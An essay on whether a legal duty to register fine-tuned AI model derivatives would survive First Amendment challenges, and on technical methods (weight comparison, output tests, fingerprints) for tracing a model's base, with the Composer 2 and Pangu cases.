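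Judge Ricardo Urbina ruled for the publishers. They never dealt with customers individually or traded for them, so under White's test the CFTC was regulating speech rather than a profession. Their publications were also more than advertising, which gets less protection, so the duty to register was a prior restraint on fully protected speech. Because some publishers might mislead their readers, the CFTC was barring all unregistered publishers from giving any advice, true or false.

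The CFTC appealed, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2000). In March 2000 it exempted newsletter publishers, software developers and website operators from the requirement, according to *First Amendment Lawsuit Ends CFTC’s Campaign Against On-Line Publishers and Software Developers* (2000) by the Institute for Justice, which represented the publishers. The appeals court therefore never reviewed the ruling. In 2005 that court denied the publishers' claim for legal fees because it found the CFTC's position "substantially justified", so the case was closer than Urbina's opinion makes it sound.

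### The program that told customers not to think

The Second Circuit upheld the registration rule in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000). Vartuli's company, AVCO, sold a trading system called Recurrence for between $1,500 and $4,500. The later versions were programs that took in live prices for Swiss franc or yen futures and signaled when to buy and sell. AVCO advertised that the system had turned $10,000 into $544,704, without mentioning that the trades were hypothetical. Customers who followed its signals lost substantial sums. The CFTC sued AVCO and Vartuli for fraud and for failing to register.

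The judges agreed with much of what the publishers had argued in *Taucher*. They called a duty to register before engaging in protected speech "a quintessential form of prior restraint" and said it made no difference that the speech came from a computer. They also thought Recurrence's signals were not commercial speech, because the signals did more than propose a sale.

AVCO still lost, because of how it had sold the program. Its advertisements promised an automatic system with "nothing to interpret" and told customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing". A customer who obeyed was only relaying the program's instructions to the market, without using any judgment. The signals were therefore not protected speech, and the government could require AVCO to register and could punish it for not doing so.

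However, the trial judge had banned AVCO and Vartuli from acting as trading advisors unless they registered. That order would have applied even if they published Recurrence as an academic commentary on the market. The Second Circuit sent the order back so that the judge could limit it to systems for automatic trading.

### Why the two cases came out differently

The courts largely agreed about registration but differed over the software. Miner's and Briese's customers had to use their own skill and knowledge to interpret the output, whereas AVCO told its customers not to interpret it. AVCO had also committed fraud, but that doesn't explain the difference, because the registration charge didn't involve fraud.

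Urbina had offered another explanation, writing that an earlier ruling against AVCO had gone the other way because AVCO gave customers extra advice by telephone and supplied brokers who would trade for them. The Second Circuit doubted that this made the advice personal, since AVCO knew nothing about its customers' needs or resources. AVCO might well have won if the court had applied only White's test.

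White's test depends on the seller's relationship with the customer, while the Second Circuit's depends on how the seller means the customer to use the output, so the two can lead to different results for the same product. White's test may carry less weight since 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection, though the Court still allows rules on professional conduct that affect speech incidentally.

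Almost nobody who publishes a derivative on Hugging Face deals with users individually, so White's test would favour nearly all of them. Under the Second Circuit's test, a fine-tune that drafts essays for a person to read and correct resembles Miner's program, while one that places orders or operates a machine without anyone checking resembles Recurrence. The same file may do either, depending on the software someone connects to it. The uploader's description could become evidence, and one that advertises a "fully autonomous trading agent" would strongly help the government.

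Mixed use would not necessarily excuse an uploader either. Some of AVCO's customers probably treated Recurrence as ordinary advice. The court accepted that its signals to those customers may have been protected speech, but held that AVCO still had to register for the rest of its business.

Both cases involved a duty much heavier than the registration considered here. The CFTC could refuse an applicant, so its system counts as licensing under the definitions used earlier. The government would stress that officials could not refuse a filing for a model. The challenger would respond by citing *Thomas* and *Watchtower*, where officials had not refused anyone either.

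### Cryptocurrency software and money transmission

A similar dispute has arisen over cryptocurrency. US law requires businesses that transmit money for others to register with FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, and makes it a crime to run an unregistered one. In 2019 guidance, FinCEN said that using software that makes transactions anonymous to pass on other people's money makes someone a money transmitter, but merely supplying the software does not.

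Roman Storm helped develop Tornado Cash, a program that mixes users' deposits so that outsiders can't tell whose money went where. When prosecutors charged him, Storm argued that publishing code is speech and that he had no control over users' money. In September 2024 the trial judge, Katherine Polk Failla, refused to dismiss the case. She held that a money transmitter need not control the funds, and that the First Amendment does not protect what code does when it runs. She added that even if it did, the law would pass intermediate scrutiny.

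In May 2025 prosecutors dropped the part of the charge that depended on failure to register. They kept the part about transmitting money known to come from crime, and a jury convicted Storm of conspiracy on that basis in August 2025. The jury could not agree on the charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. A week earlier, two developers of another mixing program, Samourai Wallet, had pleaded guilty to a similar charge. FinCEN staff had told prosecutors in 2023 that Samourai probably did not count as a money transmitter, because it never held its users' money.

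Later that August, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. Another developer, Michael Lewellen, had already asked a federal court in Texas to rule that publishing his own payment software would not make him a money transmitter. The department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Lewellen faced no credible threat of prosecution. The same argument ended Daniel Bernstein's second challenge to the encryption rules in 2003.

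None of these cases decides whether a state can require people to register before they publish software. They show that a registration duty becomes uncertain when the statute describes a kind of business and the authorities apply it to people who write code. Anyone who read FinCEN's guidance could reasonably have thought that developers who never held users' money did not have to register. A law on models could avoid that problem by stating whether it covers people who only publish weights.

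### Safeguards for a licence

Licensing is much stricter than registration, and Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any regime for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because the protections give a licensing law some chance of surviving if a court later decides that weights are speech, and the government loses little by including them if the court decides otherwise.

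*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of prior restraint. Classifying AI research as secret would be a "classic" prior restraint, and the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Requiring approval before a developer releases a model would be an "administrative" one, which courts are more likely to accept if the procedure is fair. A fair procedure has clear standards, a prompt decision and review by a judge, and it places the burden of proof on the government. These safeguards broadly follow *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship.

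Mark and Scher doubt that the First Amendment protects weights at all, so they treat the safeguards as a fallback in case it does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, summarises the paper as Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) and calls it a starting point because constitutional law is outside its team's expertise.

The safeguards suit a few dozen frontier models better than derivatives. If officials had 30 days to decide each case, about 6,000 applications for Qwen derivatives alone would be pending at any time, and each refused applicant could go to court. A plain registration duty avoids most of this because officials have nothing to decide. But an official who can reject a form as incomplete can still delay a release, so the law should treat a filing as valid as soon as the uploader sends it.

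### Anonymity

Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio and signed some of them "concerned parents and tax payers". The state fined her $100 under a law requiring a name and address on campaign literature. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the law 7–2. It held that an author's decision to remain anonymous is part of the freedom of speech, whether the author fears retaliation or just wants privacy.

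A register could let uploaders give their names only to the authority, and the government would argue that this distinguishes the case from *McIntyre*. *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) makes that argument harder. California required charities to send its attorney general the names and addresses of their major donors. The state promised to keep the lists confidential, but it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online. The Court struck down the requirement 6–3, saying that the state needed an important interest and a demand narrowly tailored to it. California was collecting sensitive information from tens of thousands of charities every year, although it needed the information in very few investigations and could have asked for it when one began.

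A challenger could say almost the same about a register of named uploaders. To warn people about a backdoor in a base model, officials need a way to reach the makers of its derivatives, and a working email address under a pseudonym is enough. If officials suspect someone of a crime, they can ask a court to make the host hand over what it knows about the account. The government's best reply is that the 2021 case concerned membership and donations, where exposure has led to threats, while most people who quantise models have nothing to fear from being known. That is true, but someone who publishes a model mocking the government that keeps the register may have something to fear.

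The publishers in *Taucher* also offered evidence that their subscribers had asked them not to give names to government agencies. Miner and Frank Taucher, the lead plaintiff, both expected to lose customers if they disclosed names. Urbina didn't need this evidence for the ruling, but a challenger to a model register would want similar evidence.

Timing matters for anonymity too. Colorado used to require people who collected petition signatures to wear a badge with their name and, when they had finished, to sign an affidavit with their name and address. In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), the Supreme Court struck down the badge requirement but spoke approvingly of the affidavit, because it didn't expose the collectors to harassment while they were speaking. A government lawyer could use this reasoning to defend a filing that names the uploader after release.

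### What the form may ask

A challenger can object to compelled disclosure even if weights are not speech, because filling in a form means making statements. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which concerned a lawyer's advertisements. Government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it offers if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome. The Second Circuit also applied this test against AVCO when it upheld a rule requiring a disclaimer on advertisements for hypothetical trading results.

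The Supreme Court limited the test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court held that the lenient test did not apply because the notice was not about the centres' own services and its subject was controversial. California also required unlicensed centres to state, in up to 13 languages, that they had no licence. The Court found this too burdensome even if the lenient test applied.

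California required large social media companies to report to its attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express a view on controversial subjects. In another case that year, the court suspended a rule requiring companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content.

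Under these rulings, the safest registration form for a derivative would require only facts about the file, namely the base model, the method of modification and the publication date. Requiring modifiers to say whether the model produces hate speech, or what harm it might do, would be much harder to defend because those answers are opinions. This is a problem for Hacker and Holweg's proposal, described earlier, that modifiers consider the consequences of their changes and file if they find a significant risk.

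### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, is the closest current test of whether a duty to register burdens speech. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) counts 12 topics that a summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the data, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. The law has no general exemption for open-weight models. The state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

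xAI argues that the law compels it to speak, that it is too vague, and that it takes trade secrets without compensation. It wants strict scrutiny. California calls the summaries factual product information and says that xAI has not identified a single secret it would have to reveal. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which is harder for the state than *Zauderer* but much easier than what xAI wanted.

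California's legal position is weaker than the outcome of the ruling suggests. Bernal faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But he also wrote that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). A challenger with more specific evidence might do better.

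xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November, when Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. By 28 November the court had not published a decision. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supports California. Its brief, described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that courts should relax their review of laws that bring out accurate facts about commercial products, as long as the burden on the company isn't undue.

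The same court recently let California require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and financial risk from climate change, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If judges drew a similar line for models, a fine-tuner would have to describe their own data and name the base model, but not account for the data Alibaba used or predict what might go wrong.

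A win for California would do less to justify requiring hobbyists to register. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech in a case about a company that sells access to its model, Grok. Someone who gives away a fine-tune isn't proposing a sale, so a court might not apply either *Zauderer* or the intermediate test for commercial speech. The government would then probably rely on *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). In that case, the Supreme Court held that a state couldn't make professional fundraisers tell each potential donor what share of past donations had gone to charity, but said the state could publish the financial forms it required them to file. A filing that doesn't change the model's own page interferes less with what the uploader says to the public, though as *X Corp.* shows, what the filing asks still matters.

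### Three designs compared

The rulings' effects vary widely by type of registration. Each design in the table covers all models within its scope, whatever they express, and requires only factual information.

| Design | Prior restraint | Loss of anonymity | Compelled disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The uploader files a legal name, an address and the base model before release | Serious, even if acceptance is automatic | Serious for pseudonymous uploaders | Modest |
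| The uploader sends the web address after release, from any working email account | Mostly avoided | Small, unless officials use the email to identify people | Small |
| A business that runs the model in a product files its name, the product and the model | Weak, except for businesses that use the model to publish | Almost none, since the uploader files nothing | Weak; the test for commercial facts probably applies |

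The ideal challenger to a rule requiring a named filing before release is someone who has fine-tuned a model to satirise a politician and wants to publish it under a pseudonym. Their lawyer would cite *Thomas*, *Watchtower* and *Taucher* on the requirement to file first, and *McIntyre* on the requirement to give a name. The government would answer that the form takes minutes, that no official can reject it and that the rule applies equally to a model that sorts invoices. It would add that the rule regulates weights because of what they can do, an argument similar to one made in Lawfare in defence of limits on releasing dangerous models.

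The government would have trouble explaining why it needs the form before release. If officials can't stop the release, learning about it a day earlier helps them very little. They can trace derivatives of a faulty base model just as well from forms filed a month later. A court applying even intermediate scrutiny might conclude that the rule restricts more speech than necessary.

A notice after release would resemble the emailed notice for encryption code, except that uploaders would have a few weeks after publishing to send it. Nobody would have to ask or tell the government anything before speaking, and the notice would contain only an address that the public can already see. Requiring the uploader to name the base model would add one more uncontroversial fact.

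The challenger's remaining argument would be about surveillance. Officials would be listing everyone who publishes models, including models that generate criticism of them, and even a pseudonymous email account can lead to a person. The government could reply that it needs the list to trace derivatives of faulty models, and that it could leave email addresses off any public version. The government would probably have the stronger argument as long as the penalty for not filing is a modest fine. But if officials could have an unregistered model taken down, uploaders would in practice need to file to keep publishing, and the challenger could again object that the duty is a prior restraint.

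If commercial deployers had to file, the government would present the filing as ordinary commercial regulation and argue that *Zauderer* governs its questions. *Thomas* and *Watchtower* both leave room for registering people who do business, and *Vartuli* upheld a registration duty for a company that sold software as an automatic service. Most of these businesses are already named in a public register, so anonymity would hardly be an issue.

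A newspaper that used a fine-tuned model to help write its articles would have the strongest remaining challenge. It could argue that having to register the model is like having to register a printing press. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of such a challenge by exempting businesses that use a model only to prepare their own publications, or by limiting the duty to businesses that let customers use one. A company that ran a public chatbot could still argue that the chatbot's answers are speech, but it would have to persuade a court that naming the model behind a commercial product burdens that speech. That argument is unlikely to succeed unless the company must also state on the form what the chatbot should be allowed to say.

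## Identifying a model's base when no one declares it

Even if courts uphold a registration duty, the authority enforcing it needs a way to find people who don't file. If uploaders label their models honestly, software can find unregistered derivatives from the labels. Otherwise, the authority needs provenance testing, which means examining a model's weights or outputs to determine whether it was made from another model.

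### What uploaders declare

Hugging Face has a base_model field where an uploader can name a model's parent. The field is optional, and the site doesn't verify what uploaders enter, as Bin Adil and Aamir point out in *modelDNA* (2026).

Most uploaders don't declare a base model. For *TensorDex*, a study of how to store models more compactly, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found usable information about a parent in only 25.8% of them. This information was missing for 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth and for more than 88% of the less popular models that make up most of the site. An earlier paper, *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025), found that fewer than 30% of models named a parent.

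A model trained from scratch has no parent, so its field is correctly left blank. But Lan and colleagues count 99.6% of the site's models as fine-tuned. If that is roughly right, about 2 million models have a parent that their uploaders haven't named in the field.

Some of those uploaders name the parent elsewhere on the page. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) ignored the base-model field and tested a simple program that picked out model names from the written description. In 2,055 test cases with known bases, the program found the right base 54.3% of the time, nearly always as the first name mentioned. The share is probably lower for models whose uploaders left the field blank, since they tend to write less about their models.

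Existing labels are mostly right but not always exact. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, checked 101 declared parents against the models' weights and found two models that didn't resemble their declared parent at all. Another 11 resembled their declared parent but were much closer to a different model. Eight of these were labelled as derived from Qwen3-1.7B, a chat model, but their weights were almost identical to those of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version from before chat training. Ritch doesn't claim that these labels are definitely wrong. But if Alibaba had introduced a fault during chat training, an official relying on the labels would probably warn the makers of eight models that never had it. Labels on adapters seem to be less reliable, judging by the earlier audit, in which only six of 80 adapters passed for their declared base.

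Other users rarely catch these mistakes. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) found that people who build on a model check its base by reading the metadata and considering the publisher's reputation, not by inspecting the model.

### Comparing two sets of weights

Provenance testing works best when the tester has the weights of both models, as an authority would if both were publicly downloadable. The tests rely on the randomness of training. A language model has thousands of internal units in each layer, and the random numbers the developer starts from determine which unit ends up with which function. Unit 500 in one model therefore has no particular relation to unit 500 in a model trained independently. Fine-tuning barely changes this arrangement, so a derivative's units still line up with those of its base.

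*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test. For each unit in one model, the software finds the most similar unit in the other. The matches are in random order if the models are unrelated, but if one derives from the other, unit 1 tends to match unit 1, unit 2 tends to match unit 2, and so on. The software measures how closely the matches follow the original order and combines the results from all layers into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this closely.

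Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 models with the same design as Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. The test found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs, each with a p-value below 10<sup>-308</sup>, too small for the computer to store. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starting points, and the test correctly showed no link, so similar training data alone doesn't produce a false match. A version of the test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral, was derived from Llama 2.

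The tester can choose this test's false-positive rate in advance. If an authority acts only on p-values below one in a million, it will wrongly link at most about one in a million unrelated pairs. This guarantee depends on assumptions about how the base was trained, but it doesn't require trusting whoever made the suspect model. The test only works on two models with the same design, and it can miss a derivative if someone has deliberately altered the file to hide its origin. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that is much harder to fool and works across designs, but it lacks the exact guarantee. On 141 unrelated pairs, its results looked like chance, as they should.

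Ritch's method, Spanner, also works across designs. It reduces each model to a compact summary and measures the distance between summaries. Ritch tested it on 117 models from 34 families. At a setting that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs, Spanner found 82 of 83 parent-child pairs, while PhyloLM, which uses only model outputs, found 55. The unrelated pairs in that test all came from different developers. When Ritch made the test harder by adding unrelated pairs from the same developer, Spanner found 78. The method is cheap enough for large scans, since comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with one another costs about $30, excluding download time.

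Downloading can be the harder part, since a million such models would take up about 16 petabytes. Bin Adil and Aamir avoid most of it by reading only samples from fixed positions in each file. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they read between 100 and 300 MB instead of about 15 GB. A check takes around two minutes, so four ordinary computers could keep up with the roughly 2,500 models a day that Hugging Face gained in the first seven months of 2026.

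Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives in its main benchmark and made no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs. They say this means only "no errors at this scale", and the true false-match rate could still be nearly 3%. The tool compares each suspect model with only 37 base models, so it can't identify derivatives of any others.

### Rebuilding a family tree

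A pairwise test can show that two models are related without showing which came first, or whether both came from a third. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, try to reconstruct the whole family. Their method has three steps:

1. Measure the distance between the weights of every pair, and group the models that are close together into families.
2. Work out the direction of each link from the number of extreme weights in each model. That number tends to grow during general training and shrink during specialised fine-tuning, so in a family of fine-tunes the model with the most extreme weights is probably the ancestor.
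3. Find the tree that links all the models with the smallest total distance while mostly respecting those directions.

The tests covered over 500 models, nearly all of them for images rather than language. A link counted as correct only if both the parent and the direction were right. In the four main collections, of 105 models each, accuracy ranged from 83% for a mix of full fine-tunes and adapter-style fine-tunes to 100% for one of the adapter collections. It was 79% for a deeper tree of 121 models in five generations. The software was given the number of families to look for and the stage of training each model had gone through, and an authority would not always know either. The method also gives each model only one parent, so it can't represent a merge.

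Officials would seldom need the exact tree showing which model was derived from which. If a base model has a backdoor, for example, they need to know which models belong to its family. The grouping step separated the families perfectly in the main experiments. Upload dates usually show which of two related models came first.

### Testing a model through its answers

If a company runs a fine-tuned model as a service and keeps the weights private, outsiders can only send it prompts and read its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only this access. The tester sends about 3,000 short random prompts to the tested model, its suspected parent and a set of unrelated control models, and records the first token of each answer. The tester then scores the suspected parent and each control by the share of prompts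 on which its first token matches the tested model's. If the suspected parent scores significantly higher than every control, the tester concludes that the tested model is derived from it.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with Qwen on 40% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 30%. The sampling error on each percentage is only about one point, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. However, similar training data could produce the gap even if the chatbot is not derived from Qwen. For example, two medical models trained independently on similar texts may agree with each other much more than with general models.

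In two collections totalling over 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of its positive results were correct. Using more prompts found more derivatives but also produced more false positives, because the test began to pick up weaker similarities with other causes. Choosing prompts on which the known models disagree gave about the same accuracy with 500 prompts. The results depended heavily on the controls. With only four chosen at random, fewer than 10% of the positive results were correct in the more varied collection.

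*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparing models' outputs is an unreliable way to identify a base, because independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a derivative and its base. Zhu and colleagues found, for example, that Code Llama's outputs differed more from those of Llama 2, its actual base, than the outputs of two unrelated models did.

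Kuditipudi and colleagues look instead for traces of the order in which the base model saw its training data. A model retains recent examples slightly better than early ones, and developers normally shuffle the data, so the order is random. The tester takes a sample of the base's training passages and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each. If it consistently assigns higher probabilities to passages from late in the base's training, it almost certainly descends from that base. An independently trained model would not reflect that order, even if it was trained on exactly the same texts.

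The test gave a p-value of 10<sup>-8</sup> or lower for all but six of 41 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, research models whose training data is public. It used about 100,000 tokens of training text for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo, or roughly 1,600 and 78,000 short passages. It also suggested that one Pythia model had been trained on a different version of the data from the one in its documentation, so even a careful research group may mislabel a model.

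An authority could rarely run this test itself, because the test requires the base model's training data in the order it was used, and most developers keep that secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only one part, such as the Wikipedia articles. They also have two versions that need only text the suspect model has written, such as posts by a suspected bot. One needs several hundred thousand tokens, and the other works with a few hundred but requires retraining copies of part of the base model.

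The table compares the main tests.

| Test | What the tester needs | Models tested | Derivatives found | False positives | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both sets of weights, same design | 21 models, 210 pairs | 69 of 69 related pairs | The tester chooses the rate | None |
| Ritch | Both sets of weights | 117 models | 82 of 83 parent-child pairs | 1% of unrelated pairs | None |
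| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of both sets of weights | 13 derivatives, 8 possible parents | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 | None |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models and the controls | Over 600 models | 80–90% | 5–10% of positive results | 3,000 prompts, or 500 chosen ones |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The suspect's answers and the base's ordered training data | 41 fine-tunes | 35 of 41 at 10<sup>-8</sup> | The tester chooses the rate | 100,000 to 5 million tokens |

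The false-positive column mixes two measures. Ritch's 1% is the share of unrelated pairs wrongly identified as related, while Nikolić and colleagues' 5–10% is the share of positive results that were wrong. The second measure depends on how many derivatives are in the collection. In their larger collection, 383 of 531 models were derivatives. If derivatives had been rare, a much larger share of the positive results would have been wrong.

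Perfect scores can also depend on how the test is designed. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies models by how they refuse requests, and its method matched all 76 derivatives tested to the correct family out of six. But every derivative belonged to one of those six families, and the method picked the closest. A scan of Hugging Face would also have to recognise models that belong to none of them.

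### Planted fingerprints and watermarks

A developer can make a base model easier to trace by planting a fingerprint before release. Developers usually do this by training the model to give particular odd answers to particular prompts. Derivatives tend to inherit these answers, and an unrelated model would almost never give them by chance. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a scheme that uses 1,024 ordinary instructions. The base model writes an unusual response to each, and the developer then trains it on those pairs, along with 296 normal examples to keep it useful. To check a suspected derivative, the tester sends it the 1,024 instructions and counts how many responses match exactly.

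Checking for a fingerprint is simple and can be done through a chat window. But the developer has to alter the model to add a fingerprint, so the method can't help with models already published. An authority would also need every developer's list of prompts for the check, and would have to keep those lists secret.

Watermarks are patterns in the text a model generates, such as a slight preference for certain words, that software can detect. They are poorly suited to open-weight models. Many schemes add the pattern as the text is generated, so anyone running the model on their own computer can leave that step out. Developers can train a watermark into the weights instead, but Kuditipudi and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning often destroys it.

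### Heavy retraining, merges and distillation

Most fine-tunes change the weights so little that tracing them is easy. Zhu and colleagues also correctly linked Llemma to Llama 2, even though it had received another 750 billion tokens of training, 37.5% of Llama 2's own total. A single outside developer who did that much training would cross the EU's one-third threshold, so a model can legally count as new and still be traceable to its base.

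Other methods weaken sooner. On Ritch's scale, identical models are 0 apart and unrelated ones about 1.57. The typical fine-tune was 0.14 from its base, but after long further training models were typically 1.44 away, nearly as far as unrelated ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the training order in an OLMo model after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, but it took 256 million tokens of queries, about 50 times as many as they used for ordinary OLMo fine-tunes.

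Merges leave good evidence in the weights because merging is roughly averaging. If y stands for the sampled weights of the merge and x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> for those of its parents, then

y ≈ a<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + a<sub>3</sub>x<sub>3</sub>, with a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub> + a<sub>3</sub> = 1,

and software can solve for the shares. Bin Adil and Aamir did this for Monarch-7B, whose maker had published the recipe as 36%, 34% and 30%. They recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. Even so, their tool labelled the result "ambiguous", because two of the parents were very similar and the method used for the merge had added a lot of noise. The tester also has to supply a list of possible parents, and if the real ones are missing from it the shares mean little.

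Quantised copies are easy to trace to their base model, but at 4 bits or fewer modelDNA can't reliably distinguish a copy that was only quantised from one that was also lightly fine-tuned, because rounding changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does. This would matter if a law required people to register fine-tunes but not quantised copies.

Weight tests cannot detect distillation. In Ritch's comparison, students were as far from their teachers as unrelated models were, and Zhu and colleagues define a distilled model as independent. Students' outputs do somewhat resemble their teachers', but PhyloLM's student-teacher distances, measured on only seven pairs, varied so much that they overlapped with the distances between unrelated models. Weight tests would therefore identify DeepSeek's R1-Distill models as derivatives of Qwen and Llama, but not of R1. If a legislature counted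 distilled models as derivatives, officials would have to prove most cases from company records or admissions.

These results all cover ordinary changes. Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to fool the test, as does *Stemma* (2026), another output-only method. Bin Adil and Aamir accept that a determined adversary can defeat theirs. Testing is therefore most useful for finding people who forgot or didn't bother to file, and much less useful for finding those trying to fool the test, whom a regulator would most like to find.

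### What a scan of a million models would flag

Suppose an authority scans 1,000,000 models for unregistered derivatives of one family, and 10,000 of them (1%) are such derivatives. The test detects 95% of the derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of the other models.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 unregistered derivatives | 9,500 | 500 |
| 990,000 other models | 9,900 | 980,100 |

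More than half of the 19,400 flags would be wrong. The test is as accurate as it was in the laboratory, but other models outnumber unregistered derivatives 99 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false flags. If 10% of the models were unregistered derivatives, rather than 1%, 95,000 of the 104,000 flags would be right.

modelDNA's published result of no errors is still compatible with a 3% error rate, which would mean up to about 27,000 wrong flags here.

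The simplest remedy is to run a second test on the flagged models. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, 9,025 derivatives and only 99 other models would remain flagged. Two output tests wouldn't be independent, because similar training data could cause false matches in both. The weight test by Zhu and colleagues would be a better second step. With a threshold of 10<sup>-8</sup>, it would be unlikely to produce even one false match among the 990,000 other models, as long as its assumptions held. The test works only on models with public weights and the same design as the base.

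The authority would still need a person to review each case before it sent a penalty notice. *AttnDiff* (2026), which presents another weight-based method, warns that wrong attributions could lead to unjustified legal accusations against open-source developers, and recommends human review. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake their tool could make, so it gives no firm verdict in doubtful cases, and its strongest finding is that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another's. An official could reasonably write to an uploader on the basis of such a finding to ask about the model's base, and many uploaders would probably just fill in the missing field.

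### How outsiders traced Composer 2 to Kimi

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. The company said it had continued training a base model but did not name it. BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that a developer known as Fynn found the model's internal name, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", while examining Cursor's API. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good answers. Moonshot staff then found that Composer 2 split text into tokens exactly as Kimi does. This was weaker evidence than the name, because a developer can reuse another model's tokenizer without using its weights.

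Cursor confirmed the link within days. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it had used Kimi under an "authorized commercial partnership" through the hosting company Fireworks AI. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the launch post should have mentioned Kimi.

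On Robinson's figures, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot had. Composer 2 is therefore a rare derivative that would easily pass the EU's one-third test. Its base was revealed only by a stray label, even though it came from a well-known company with a commercial agreement and so should be the easiest kind of derivative for a regulator to deal with.

An authority would have struggled to prove by testing that Cursor's model was based on Kimi K2.5. Cursor hadn't published the weights, so an authority could have tested only the model's outputs. Nikolić and colleagues tested models of up to 4 billion parameters and Kuditipudi and colleagues up to 12 billion, whereas Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion, and Cursor had retrained it heavily. Moonshot could have looked for traces of its own training order, but it already knew that Cursor had used its model. The quickest method would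 have been to require Cursor to disclose the base model.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the group measured how widely the attention weights, which relate the words in a text to one another, were spread around their average in each layer. It argued that the pattern of these measurements from the first layer to the last survives further training. The patterns for Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match. Pairs of unrelated models typically scored between about 0.3 and 0.7, and known derivatives above 0.9.

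Huawei denied that it had derived Pangu from Qwen. The group's analysis then disappeared from its public repository, and the argument continued in the international press, though no neutral party could rerun the analysis. People argued for days about what the score of 0.927 meant until someone compared it with the scores for unrelated models.

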